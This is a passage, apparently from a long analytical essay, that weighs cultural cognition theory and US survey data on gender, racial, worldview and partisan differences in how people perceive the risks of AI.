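The psychologist Sander van der Linden has objected that cultural cognition is circular, because the worldview questions are about political attitudes. For example, one of Kahan's statements is that government regulations are "almost always a waste of everyone's time and money". People who agree with it will probably oppose environmental regulation, and calling them individualists explains little. Sjöberg found that Dake's scales and a conventional measure of liberalism and conservatism had almost the same pattern of correlations across the 36 social problems.

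Kahan accepts much of this. In the Cultural Cognition Project blog post *Cultural vs. ideological cognition, part 3*, he describes worldview and ideology as two imperfect indicators of one underlying disposition, much as several test questions can measure one ability. He prefers the worldview scales because he finds them more useful, and he calls it "statistically mindless" to use regression to separate the influence of the two.

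That reply answers the charge of circularity but weakens the 2005 draft, which had used exactly such regressions to argue that worldview matters beyond politics. If worldview and politics measure the same thing, the draft's finding that worldview explains racial differences in perceived environmental risk may mean only that Black and white Americans have different politics. The charge of circularity is weaker against the interaction with gender, because the wording of the hierarchy scale doesn't guarantee that hierarchical men will worry less than hierarchical women about guns and pollution, or that both will worry more than egalitarians about abortion.

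### Tests outside the United States

Kahan's team wrote its statements for Americans, and some, such as those on racial discrimination, refer to American history. Lord (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, notes that the available American scales are less reliable and predict risk ratings less well in other countries. The largest test abroad, *Truth over identity?* (2022), used answers from 44,378 people in 21 European countries, Russia and Israel. Egalitarians and communitarians were slightly more concerned about climate change, but cultural cognition, even broadly defined, explained only 3.8% of the variation in beliefs about the climate and 0.6% of the variation in what people did about it.

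Kahan sees no reason why a Swede and an American should attach the same meaning to a statement about "welfare cheats". He expects researchers to write new statements for each country, and he thinks the hazards that divide people will also differ between countries. Lord's work gives him some support. Lord wrote British scales, tested them on a representative sample of 1,533 people and found that they broadly predicted risk ratings in the expected directions.

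But this flexibility makes the theory harder to disprove. If worldview fails to predict perceived risk somewhere, a defender can always blame the survey statements used to measure worldview or the choice of hazard. Researchers can guard against this only by committing to both in advance.

### Does worldview cause perceived risk?

A survey cannot show that worldviews shape perceived risk, because fear of crime might make someone more hierarchical, or upbringing might produce both the fear and the worldview. Lord therefore tried to change people's worldviews in an experiment with 594 people. He reminded some of them of death and exposed them to egalitarian ideas, hoping the combination would make them more egalitarian. Their risk ratings did not change, but neither did their worldview scores, so the experiment could not test whether worldviews affect perceived risk.

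Kahan's team varied what people read in an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms. About 80% of the public had heard little or nothing about it. Among the roughly 1,850 Americans in the experiment, people with opposite worldviews had similar opinions if they received no further information. Reading a balanced account of risks and benefits drove the two groups apart. In a statistical model, an estimated 86% of hierarchical individualists who read it thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 23% of egalitarian communitarians.

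*The Second National Risk and Culture Study* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) found that who makes an argument also affects how people respond to it. Hierarchists and egalitarians disagreed less about vaccinating girls against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, when people who shared their values took unexpected positions. These experiments are the best evidence for identity-protective cognition. They show that people with different worldviews respond differently to the same information. But researchers can't assign worldviews at random, so some other trait associated with worldview could explain the difference.

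Related work on motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, has produced mixed results. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) asked people to interpret a small table of results. Those who were good with numbers did well when the table was about a skin cream, but when it was about gun control, they divided along political lines even more than other people did. If skill with evidence generally helps people defend their side, highly educated people should also be the most divided over climate change. *Truth over identity?* found that they were not, and that more educated people believed more strongly in climate change whatever their politics. Education is only a rough measure of skill with numbers, so this is not a direct replication.

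Researchers also dispute whether facts can persuade people at all on a subject that divides them culturally. In 2015 van der Linden and three colleagues reported that telling Americans about the scientific consensus on climate change strengthened their belief in climate change and, in turn, their support for action. Kahan reanalysed the data in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* and found no significant difference in either between people who saw the message and a control group.

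### What the theory would predict about AI

The theory's predictions for AI depend on whose status people think AI supports. If Americans see AI mainly as an industry that regulators want to restrain, perceptions of its risks should follow the same pattern as perceptions of environmental risks. Hierarchical individualists would rate AI safest, egalitarian communitarians would rate it most dangerous, and Black Americans would on average be more worried than white Americans.

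AI's critics and promoters do not divide neatly by worldview. A hierarchist might admire the companies that build AI or dislike a machine that takes over the work of teachers, clergy and skilled tradesmen. An individualist might welcome a profitable tool or fear that governments will use it for surveillance. Some egalitarians object that AI concentrates wealth, and others hope it will bring cheap medical and legal advice to people who cannot afford a professional. A researcher who chooses among these plausible explanations after seeing the data can make the theory fit almost any result.

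AI may also never become a cultural dispute of this kind. *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* (2016) acknowledges that cultural cognition, even combined with research on gut feelings about danger, does not explain why so few risks divide the public. The Cultural Cognition Project now attributes these divisions to "toxic memes", messages that turn a position on a factual question into a sign of loyalty to a group. Until positions on AI become signs of loyalty in this way, worldview might predict very little about who fears it.

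The nanotechnology experiment suggests particular caution in interpreting early polls. People who already knew about nanotechnology thought well of it, but they also rated nuclear power, guns and the internet as low-risk, and they were disproportionately hierarchical individualists. Learning about nanotechnology had not made them optimistic. If the first enthusiastic users of AI were a similar group, their confidence is a poor guide to how other people will feel once they know as much.

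If identity-protective cognition produces the gender gap in views of AI, the gap should be wide among hierarchists and close to zero among egalitarian communitarians. A gap of about the same size in every worldview group would need another explanation.

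## How large is the gender gap in views of AI?

In the United States, more women than men expect AI to do harm, and far fewer expect it to do good. The most detailed recent figures come from a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, whose report *The gender gap in AI* (2026) gives the answers for women and men separately.

| | Women | Men | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect on society over 20 years** | | | |
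| Negative | 43% | 36% | +7 |
| Positive | 11% | 22% | −11 |
| Not sure | 15% | 12% | +3 |
| **Effect on oneself over 20 years** | | | |
| Negative | 33% | 27% | +6 |
| Positive | 17% | 29% | −12 |
| Not sure | 22% | 16% | +6 |
| **Pace of AI's advance** | | | |
| Too quick | 68% | 58% | +10 |
| About right | 14% | 23% | −9 |
| Not sure | 17% | 15% | +2 |

The gaps in positive and negative answers are well outside the margin of error of about 3 points. Still, more men expected AI to harm society than to benefit it, and most men thought it was advancing too quickly. The balance of opinion differed between men and women only when Pew asked about their own lives. Men were evenly split on that question, while women were about twice as likely to expect a negative effect as a positive one. Pew has found similar gender differences among teenagers.

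### Hope, fear and "not sure"

On both of Pew's questions about the next 20 years, the gender gap was wider in positive answers than in negative ones. This is partly because more women than men answered "not sure", which widens the gap in positive answers and narrows it in negative ones.

Among people who gave an opinion, 51% of women and 41% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society, while 13% of women and 25% of men expected a positive one. The two gaps are then almost equal, at 10 and 12 points. In relative terms, the gap is still larger for positive views, because men were nearly twice as likely as women to expect a positive effect, while women were about a quarter more likely than men to expect a negative one.

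A telephone poll a month later found the opposite pattern, with a larger gender gap in concern than in excitement. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a random sample of 1,397 adults separately how excited and how concerned they were about AI. Forty-four per cent of women and 32% of men were very concerned. Including those who were somewhat concerned, the figures were 87% and 73%, a gap of 14 points. The gap in excitement was 9 points, with 31% of women and 40% of men at least somewhat excited. Just 2% of each gender gave no answer to either question, so uncertainty could not distort the comparison as it did in Pew's survey.

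The margin of error for a gender gap in the Quinnipiac poll is about 7 points, so the difference between gaps of 14 and 9 points could easily be due to chance. Women seem to be both more fearful and less hopeful than men, and which gap looks larger depends partly on how pollsters ask the questions.

Women also express more uncertainty than men about AI policy. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, polled 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) includes six questions on how the government should oversee advanced AI, and on each, women were 6 to 10 percentage points more likely than men to answer "not sure". For example, 18% of women and 9% of men were unsure when asked to choose between company-led and government-led safety standards. The poll can't show whether women know less about these proposals or are more willing to admit that they don't know.

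### A clear gap that explains very little

Some researchers have concluded that demographic traits hardly matter to how concerned people are about AI. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports a study by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. In October 2025, 403 online participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The team averaged each person's ratings and tried to predict the averages from twelve traits, including gender, age, education, income and politics. Together, these traits explained only 8% of the variation between people.

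Travis M. takes this as evidence that concern about AI is shared across demographic groups. Yet only two traits, being a woman and spirituality, had statistically significant associations that the team did not consider negligible.

The study's result is consistent with Pew's poll. The coefficient for being a woman was 0.25, which, judging by its reported precision, is about a quarter of a standard deviation. A gap of this size explains only about 1.5% of the variation between people, but if views follow a bell curve, it puts about 55% of women and 45% of men above the midpoint between the two averages. That 10-point difference matches the gap in negative views among people who gave Pew an opinion about society.

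Some of Pew's other questions show a larger gap. Among men, 25% have positive views, compared with 13% of women. If views follow a bell curve, that difference corresponds to an effect size of about 0.45. The gap in the share who think AI is advancing too quickly corresponds to about 0.4, again excluding people who were unsure. By the usual convention, the American gender gap in views of AI is small to medium, depending on the question.

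The size of the gap may differ in other countries, as it did in Sweden for other hazards.

### The trend since 2021

In November 2021, 13% of women and 22% of men told Pew they were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI programs in daily life. The figures appear in the World Economic Forum's *How does gender impact opinions about artificial intelligence?*, a reprint of Pew Research Center's *U.S. women more concerned than men about some AI developments*. Gender differences remained after the analysts controlled for party, education, race and ethnicity.

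Americans as a whole have since become much more negative. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio was more than five to one, compared with about two to one in 2021. A change of wording may have contributed, because the 2021 question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". But Roser also compared five recent, differently worded surveys of random samples, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

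The gender gap seems to have stayed about the same size during this decline. It was 9 points on excitement in 2021, 10 points on concern in Pew's June 2025 survey, and 11 points on expected benefits to society in February 2026. Because these figures come from different questions, they can't show whether the gap changed by a few points, but they make it unlikely that it closed or doubled.

The gap appears to be growing, according to one survey. In late September 2026, Morgan Stanley asked 2,000 consumers whether they saw AI positively or negatively. *Women don't like AI. They have reasons* (Peck, 2026) reports a net score (the positive share minus the negative share) of +30 for men and −1 for women. Women's score had fallen from +6 in April, while men's had stayed roughly steady.

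A net score makes a gap look large because it adds the difference in positive views to the difference in negative views. Pew's February figures for society give net scores of −32 for women and −14 for men, a gap of 18 points, compared with 31 in Morgan Stanley's survey. Morgan Stanley's respondents were also favourable to AI overall, unlike those in any of the surveys Roser compared, so the sample or the question may have been unusual. The fall among women is weak evidence of a trend because, with about 1,000 women in each round, a net score could move by about 8 points by chance, even if the bank had drawn its samples at random.

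Other autumn figures add little about gender. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) came out in October but uses Pew's February data. Also in October, 64% of Americans told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Pew found almost the same share, 63%, in February, which suggests that opinion on this question, at least, had settled.

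### Does using AI close the gap?

Women may be warier of AI because they have less experience with it. If so, the gap in attitudes should have narrowed as women quickly took up chatbots. In 2024, 28% of women and 39% of men had used one. By February 2026, 47% of women and 50% of men had, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

In 2024, Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had *ever used* one, but in 2026 it asked everyone whether they *ever use* one. The newer wording excludes people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so it probably did not inflate the increase in reported use, though it may have affected women's and men's answers differently.

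Near-equal use has not brought equal attitudes, which is a serious problem for the simplest version of the unfamiliarity explanation. Having used a chatbot is a crude measure of familiarity, however, and men remain ahead on most of the finer ones:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot daily | 20% | 27% |
| Have heard a lot about AI | 41% | 55% |
| Are extremely or very confident using chatbots | 15% | 22% |
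| Say chatbots help their productivity | 25% | 35% |
| Use ChatGPT | 44% | 44% |
| Use Gemini | 20% | 29% |
| Use Copilot | 13% | 22% |

A defender of the explanation could say that people learn little from trying ChatGPT occasionally and that the gap will close once women use AI as often as men do.

Gottfried and colleagues report that, among adults who had heard a lot about AI, 20% expected it to be good for society and 39% expected it to be bad. Among those who had heard a little, 13% expected it to be good and 41% expected it to be bad. Adults who had heard more about AI were therefore more likely to expect it to be good for society, but hardly less likely to expect it to be bad.

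Women were 14 points less likely than men to have heard a lot about AI. If awareness caused the whole 7-point difference in hope, it would account for 14% of 7 points, or about 1 point of the 11-point gender gap in hope. It would account for even less of the gap in fear. This probably overstates the effect of awareness, because people who have heard a lot about AI are disproportionately men, and part of their optimism may be due to gender instead.

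Other surveys found similar results. Clearer Thinking found no association between people's self-rated knowledge of AI and their concern. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share who were very concerned was highest among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI (50%) and lowest among those who felt they knew hardly anything (31%). Daily use might matter more than awareness, but a link between use and optimism would be hard to interpret, because people who expect little from AI have less reason to use it every day.

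### Which harms divide women and men?

An October 2025 poll of 803 Maryland adults gives the clearest comparison between harms, because the interviewers asked about each in the same way. *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Grutzik, 2025) reports how many of the respondents who had heard at least a little about AI were "very" concerned about each harm.

| Possible harm | Women | Men | Gender gap (points) |
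|---|---|---|---|
| AI and automation replacing jobs | 67% | 50% | +17 |
| Effects on education and critical thinking | 72% | 56% | +16 |
| Environmental impact of data centres | 63% | 51% | +12 |
| Facial recognition in law enforcement | 54% | 43% | +11 |
| Decline in personal connections | 57% | 55% | +2 |
| Identity theft or impersonation | 84% | 82% | +2 |
| Misinformation and propaganda | 84% | 87% | −3 |

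The gaps in this poll have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the first four are probably real and the other three are indistinguishable from zero.

Concern about identity theft and misinformation was high overall but still left room for women to exceed men, and neither showed a gender gap. On a bell curve, the 17-point gap on jobs is a shift of about 0.44 standard deviations. The same shift would have made about 91% of women very concerned about identity theft, but the actual figure was 84%. The loss of personal connections showed no gap either, although little more than half of each gender was very concerned about it.

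Morgan Stanley's survey supports part of this pattern. Among people with negative views of AI, roughly equal shares of women and men cited scams and misinformation as reasons. More women than men objected to having a data centre near their home (44% against 36%), while more men cited privacy (49% against 39%). Fewer men than women had a negative view, so the men who answered were a smaller and more critical group, and their answers do not show that men in general worry more about privacy.

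The evidence on jobs is less consistent. In Maryland, the gender gap was widest on jobs, but Uğur and Dursun found no reliable gap using different questions and a non-random sample. Someone can also be very concerned that AI will replace jobs in general without fearing for their own. Ranking harms by the size of their gender gaps would be rash until the same questions have produced the same order in several places.

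The gap may be even wider when people can picture a machine putting someone in physical danger. In Pew's 2021 survey, 17% of women and 37% of men thought driverless cars were a good idea for society. A third of women and a fifth of men expected the cars to increase traffic deaths and injuries. Women were also more concerned about computer programs that diagnose medical problems (43% of women, 27% of men). The survey predates the spread of chatbots and driverless taxis, and many people have since been able to form an opinion from experience.

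There is plenty of evidence about overall concern over human extinction, the most extreme harm, but much less about how that concern differs by gender. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to a later Quinnipiac University Poll release also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled that spring thought AI was *likely* to drive humanity extinct. The first poll measured concern about a possibility and the second measured judgements of probability, which may explain much of the difference.

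Clearer Thinking's study comes closest to testing for a gender gap. One of its 16 problems was superintelligence, which the team described as AI that far exceeds human abilities, might escape control and could end all life on Earth. Travis M. lists no association between being a woman and concern about superintelligence.

However, the study listed only correlations above 0.15, equivalent to an effect size of about 0.3. A gender gap as large as the one Pew found in negative views of society would have fallen below that cut-off. Concern about autonomous weapons passed it with a correlation of 0.17, but the uncertainty range was 0.07 to 0.26. With only about 400 participants, the study is too small to show that women fear autonomous weapons more than men do but fear superintelligence equally.

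## Does the white male effect carry over to AI?

In the United States, the white male effect carries over to AI for gender but not for race. Men see less risk from AI than women do, but White Americans expect more harm from it than Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans do, which reverses the original finding on race.

### Race

The best recent figures come from the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues:

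| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect on society over 20 years** | | | | |
| Negative | 43% | 36% | 35% | 24% |
| Positive | 15% | 18% | 15% | 30% |
| Not sure | 12% | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| **Effect on oneself over 20 years** | | | | |
| Negative | 33% | 26% | 26% | 20% |
| Positive | 21% | 23% | 20% | 41% |
| **Margin of error (points)** | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

White adults were more likely than any other group to expect AI to have a negative effect on society, and each difference exceeds the margin of error of 5 to 6 points. However, more Black and Hispanic adults were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 49% of white adults expected a negative effect, compared with 43% of both Black and Hispanic adults, a difference of about 6 points that is only slightly larger than chance would explain. The 23-point difference between white and Asian adults is much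 larger than chance would explain.

Age, income and politics probably do not explain why white adults are more negative about AI than Black and Hispanic adults. White Americans are older on average, have higher incomes and are more likely to be Republican. In this survey, people over 65, people with high incomes and Republicans were all less likely than average to expect AI to harm society. Adjusting for these traits should therefore widen the racial difference, if it has any effect.

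Pew interviewed people in English and Spanish, so its figures for Asian adults cover only English speakers and leave out many recent immigrants, whose views could differ in either direction. Asian adults were also much more likely to use AI chatbots (70%, compared with 46% to 49% of the other groups). Their optimism has some precedent, since Asian men also gave low risk ratings in the surveys of the 1990s.

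Other American surveys show a similar pattern. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, found that nonwhite participants, particularly Black participants, trusted AI more than white participants did and were more willing to adopt it. They more often compared it to a god or a genie, while white participants more often compared it to a search engine. A god or a genie is powerful and hard to control, so trust in AI evidently does not depend on seeing it as a modest tool. Fox News (2026) polled 1,005 registered voters in January 2026 and found that white voters were more likely than nonwhite voters to say that the country was adopting AI too quickly.

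### White men compared with everyone else

White adults are more worried about AI than other adults, so the original white male effect cannot describe these answers. If white men were less worried than everyone else, as in the original finding, they would pull the average for white adults below that of other adults.

Gottfried and colleagues did not report figures for women and men within each racial group. The next table shows two invented sets of figures for the share of adults who expect AI to harm society. Both roughly match the published totals for women, men and white adults, assuming that six in ten adults are white.

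| | Same gender gap in every group | Gender gap only among white adults |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 37% |
| White women | 47% | 49% |
| Other men | 32% | 35% |
| Other women | 39% | 35% |

If the gender gap is the same in every racial group, race and gender matter separately, and white men are about as worried as nonwhite women. If only white adults have a gender gap, part of the 1994 finding holds, but white women are the unusual group, not white men. A table of this kind with real figures would settle the question, and Pew's survey may be just large enough to provide one. The margin of error for the difference between white and Black adults' gender gaps is about 10.5 points, and the right-hand column implies a difference of 12. Combining several surveys would give a firmer answer and let researchers analyze Black, Hispanic and Asian adults separately.

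One doctoral dissertation, Livingston's *Artificial Intelligence Aversion in Public Policy* (2024), directly tested whether the white male effect extends to AI. Livingston surveyed 834 Americans recruited through Lucid, which supplies opt-in survey respondents. The main outcome was an index of aversion to AI. Livingston compared white women, white men and Black women with Black men, holding knowledge of AI and experience with it constant.

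| | Men | Women | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 (baseline) | 0.11 | +0.11 |
| White | 0.24 | 0.32 | +0.08 |

White men were significantly more averse to AI than Black men, by about a third of a standard deviation. The gender gap was about the same size among White and Black respondents, which supports the view that race and gender matter separately. But only about 108 respondents were Black, and the gender gap among them could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.37. Livingston describes this gap as just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.102), but the published estimate and standard error imply a *p*-value of about 0.4.

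The evidence on perceived risk is weaker still, because only half of the respondents answered those questions. The four groups ranked in the same order, with Black men lowest and white women highest, but no group differed significantly from Black men. Livingston's survey is therefore good evidence that white men are not the group most comfortable with AI, but it doesn't reliably show how the gender gap varies by race.

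The Fox News poll suggests that nonwhite Americans are not uniformly relaxed about AI. In it, 33% of nonwhite women said AI had harmed them in their own lives so far, compared with 20% of all voters. The 33% figure may be too high, because Fox News highlighted nonwhite women as one of the groups most likely to report harm, and the highest figures picked from many small groups tend to be exaggerated. A group can also report more harm to date even if its members are less likely to think AI is moving too fast.

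Gender differences may also vary from one minority to another. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed how a diverse group of people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. White and South Asian women reported more safety problems than men of the same background, while other Asian women reported fewer. The raters judged particular conversations, so their answers do not show how dangerous they thought AI was in general.

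### Discrimination and power

Black and Hispanic adults are no more worried about AI than white adults are, although the power explanation that Flynn and colleagues proposed seems to predict that they would be. According to Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, people think that AI design reflects the views of men and white adults better than those of other groups.

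World Risk Poll's *People who have experienced discrimination have stronger views on AI* allows a more direct test. It uses a global survey to compare people who say they have faced discrimination because of race, nationality, skin colour or gender with people who say they have not. When asked about the next 20 years, 35% of those who had faced discrimination expected AI mostly to harm people in their country, compared with 32% of the others. But they were also slightly more likely to expect AI mostly to help (35% against 33%), and less likely to have no opinion. Among people who chose either help or harm, the split was almost identical in the two groups.

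The gap was larger in some countries than the global average. In 16 countries, the share expecting harm was at least 10 percentage points higher among people who had faced discrimination than among those who had not. It was 26% against 14% in Norway, 26% against 15% in Denmark and 21% against 11% in Sweden. The United States was not among the 16. In a survey of so many countries, some gaps of this size will occur by chance, especially where few people report discrimination. But the Scandinavian results are similar to one another, and they match the earlier finding that people with foreign backgrounds in Sweden perceived more risk than native Swedes.

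Discrimination may therefore raise perceived risk from AI in some countries, but not everywhere, and it cannot explain the American racial pattern. People who have been treated unfairly by officials, employers or doctors may expect a machine to be fairer. This is a guess, because none of these surveys asked whether respondents would trust a person or a machine more.

### Worldview

The most thorough study of worldview and AI, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023), used surveys from April and May 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT's release. The respondents were 3,524 American adults recruited through Lucid and 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. They said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported its use, careful management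 and regulation by government. These questions measured expected benefit and support, which are related to perceived risk but distinct from it.

The team used four statements to measure each of four values: individualism and egalitarianism (both from Kahan's scales), general risk aversion, and techno-scepticism. One of the techno-scepticism statements was that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable."

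O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together that uses several survey answers to measure a trait that cannot be observed directly. In this model, values and demographic traits influence how much benefit people expect from AI, and all three influence how far people support using or regulating it. The researchers assumed these directions of influence, and the model cannot prove them. To see how much values mattered, they compared the full model with one that left out the effects of values on views of AI.

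| Variation explained | Without values | With values |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit to oneself | 13% | 27% |
| Expected benefit to society | 11% | 26% |
| Support for using AI | 46% | 47% |
| Support for careful management | 9% | 24% |
| Support for government regulation | 8% | 20% |

Adding values to the model roughly doubled its ability to explain who expected to benefit from AI. It hardly changed the model's ability to explain support for using AI, because the model already included expected benefit, which predicts that support very well.

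Comparing this result with the much lower 5% that Sjöberg reported for European studies overstates the support for cultural theory. The increase comes from all four values together, and one of them, techno-scepticism, is already close to an opinion about AI, since people who are uncomfortable with new technologies will naturally be wary of AI. The figures do not show how much individualism and egalitarianism would explain by themselves.

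Individualists were more supportive of AI, as cultural theory predicts. Egalitarians were also more supportive, although Douglas and Wildavsky expected them to distrust industry and its products. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that the public may see automated decisions as a check on unfair hierarchies. Risk-averse people were more supportive too, which was unexpected given research on other technologies. This may be because the model included techno-scepticism, which already accounted for unease about machines.

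Men still expected more benefit from AI and were more supportive of its use after the model accounted for values, education, income, type of job and politics. Differences in worldview therefore do not fully explain the gender gap. Identity-protective cognition predicts that the gap is wider among people with particular worldviews, but the team did not test this.

Livingston's later survey matches the 2021 result for egalitarians but not for individualists. Respondents rated how well each of four short descriptions of an outlook on life fitted them. Those who identified most with the egalitarian description were the least averse to AI. Individualists, who had been supportive in 2021, were significantly more averse, as were fatalists, who feel they have little control over their lives. The difference between hierarchists and egalitarians was of borderline significance. The two surveys' methods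 differ too much to show whether opinion changed between them.

What AI means to people may also depend on what they know about a particular use. In the 2021 survey, egalitarian members of the public supported autonomous weapons more than others did, while egalitarian students supported them less. Respondents read a short description that mentioned both the danger of an arms race and the possibility of keeping soldiers out of danger. The students had probably heard more about the campaign against such weapons, which was well known among AI researchers. If so, egalitarian views of AI in 2021 could still change as arguments about it spread.

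*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) offers broader support for cultural theory. It sorted 5,255 respondents from an earlier Pew survey into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more serious it considered dangers on the road. The study takes this as evidence that an underlying worldview shapes both judgements. But the link could also be explained by a general tendency to give high or low ratings, which Sjöberg found in his own data.

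### Politics

The white male effect emerged from research on hazards such as pollution and nuclear power, which conservatives tended to rate as less dangerous than others did. Early studies of AI found the reverse. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) asked 400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online tasks, how risky it was to rely on AI. More socially conservative people saw more risk in medical AI and driverless cars (standardised associations of 0.14 and 0.22, adjusted for age, gender, education and income). For AI in general, the association was only 0.08 and was not significant.

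A further experiment with 502 people found the same contrast between uses. Conservatism predicted higher perceived risk when AI was driving a car, but not when it was recommending music. Castelo and Ward argue that conservatives are more sensitive to threats and therefore avoid AI when mistakes would be serious.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with the older evidence. If conservatives were generally more sensitive to serious threats, they should also have been more worried about nuclear waste and pollution. Cultural cognition explains why conservatives played down industrial hazards, but not why they were wary of driverless cars. In the study, gender predicted risk ratings more consistently than politics did. Women's ratings were 7 to 11 points higher than men's on a scale from 0 to 100, including for AI in general.

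O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that conservatives were less supportive of AI in general, but more supportive of using it to predict crime and control weapons. This pattern fits cultural cognition better, because people who value order and military strength may be judging the institutions that would use AI this way.

By 2026 the political pattern had reversed. Gottfried and colleagues report that 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans, counting independents who lean towards each party, expected AI to harm society. This 6-point gap is about as large as the gender gap on the same question. Other polls found wider differences. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were *very* concerned about AI. Adding those who were somewhat concerned raises the figures to 89% and 78%, so the parties differed more in how concerned they were than in whether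 they were concerned at all. In April, Fox News found that 53% of Republican voters had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

These polls are not strictly comparable with the 2021 studies, which measured ideology instead of party and used opt-in samples. Livingston found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats, which would fit a gradual reversal but could also reflect the small sample.

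Pew's questions about trust are better evidence of change because it asked them in both 2024 and 2026. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans had similar views on whether American companies would develop AI responsibly, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence that they would.

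The political divide over AI now looks more like the one over pollution, with Democrats more worried and Republicans more trusting of industry. Cultural cognition is consistent with this if AI has only recently acquired a political meaning. A simpler possible explanation is that people trust a technology more when their own party is in charge of it. A change of president would help distinguish the two, because the gap should shrink or reverse if partisans are mainly reacting to who governs, but persist if the dispute is rooted in worldview.

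## Why do women rate AI as riskier than men do?

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the gender gap. Women may dislike gambles more than men do, or hold jobs that AI is more likely to change. They may know less about AI, or feel less sure of what they know. They may also worry more about harm to other people, or fear abuses aimed at women, such as sexual deepfakes. If one of these differences helps explain the gap, the gap should be smaller between women and men who are similar in that respect.

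*Explaining Women's Skepticism toward Artificial Intelligence* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, January 2026) reports a survey designed to test risk orientation and risk exposure as explanations for the gender gap.

### A preference for the sure thing

In November 2023 the polling company YouGov put the team's questions to 3,049 Americans and Canadians from its opt-in panel. The average ratings of 4.87 for women and 4.38 for men appear to come from a regression that held age, education and country constant, so differences in those traits do not explain the gap. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* gives the scale as 1 to 10, but the paper's figure captions give it as 0 to 10.

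Across education levels, women were more likely than men to choose a certain $1,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000. The gender gap in views of AI appeared only among people who chose the certain $1,000.

This result supports the risk explanation, but not fully. If women rated AI as riskier only because more of them are cautious, cautious women and cautious men would rate it the same. They did not, so the two groups must differ in some other way. The lottery question may be too crude to measure how strongly people dislike risk. The gamble is worth $1,000 on average, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly should take the sure sum, and the women who took it may dislike risk more than the men who did. Offering the same people increasingly large prizes for gambling would show whether these women are more averse to risk.

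### When job gains are certain

The team recorded its predictions before collecting data for its experiment on an employer considering generative AI. There was no gender gap in support when the chance of net job gains was 100%, but women's support fell faster than men's as that chance dropped to 30%.

The gender gap in support disappeared when job gains were certain, which suggests that women's lower support depended on the chance of a bad result for jobs. Women who distrusted AI because of its effects on privacy, or because it was unfamiliar, would still have had those reasons, so a gap should have remained if such reasons had mattered much here. Because the researchers set the odds themselves, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between two survey answers.

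Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty." The experiment does not quite establish that, because lowering the chance of job gains from 100% to 30% makes the outcome worse as well as less certain. Women might dislike uncertainty more than men do, or they might mind job losses more.

Let *p* be the chance of net job gains. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when either result is guaranteed and highest at 50%. The chance of a bad result is 1 − *p*. The two explanations then predict different gaps between men's and women's support:

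$$\text{dislike of uncertainty: } k\,p(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{dislike of job losses: } m(1-p)$$

Here *k* and *m* are the extra weights that women give to uncertainty and to job losses. Both formulas give no gap when the chance of job gains is 100% and a gap when it is 30%, as the team found. They differ most when the chance is 0%. A dislike of uncertainty would then produce no gap, because the outcome would be certain, while a dislike of job losses would produce the widest gap. Adding a 0% condition to the experiment would distinguish the two explanations.

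*Gender differences in optimism, loss aversion and attitudes towards risk* (Dawson, 2023) similarly distinguishes how likely people think a bad outcome is from how painful they expect it to be. Magistro's team fixed the likelihood, so its experiment mostly tested reactions to known odds. In ordinary surveys, people estimate the odds themselves, and men's estimates may be more optimistic.

The experiment also covered only one type of harm, so it cannot explain why women in Maryland were more concerned than men about the environmental impact of data centres. The employer was hypothetical, so nobody's job was at stake. The data are from late 2023, when fewer women than men had tried a chatbot, and that difference has since almost disappeared.

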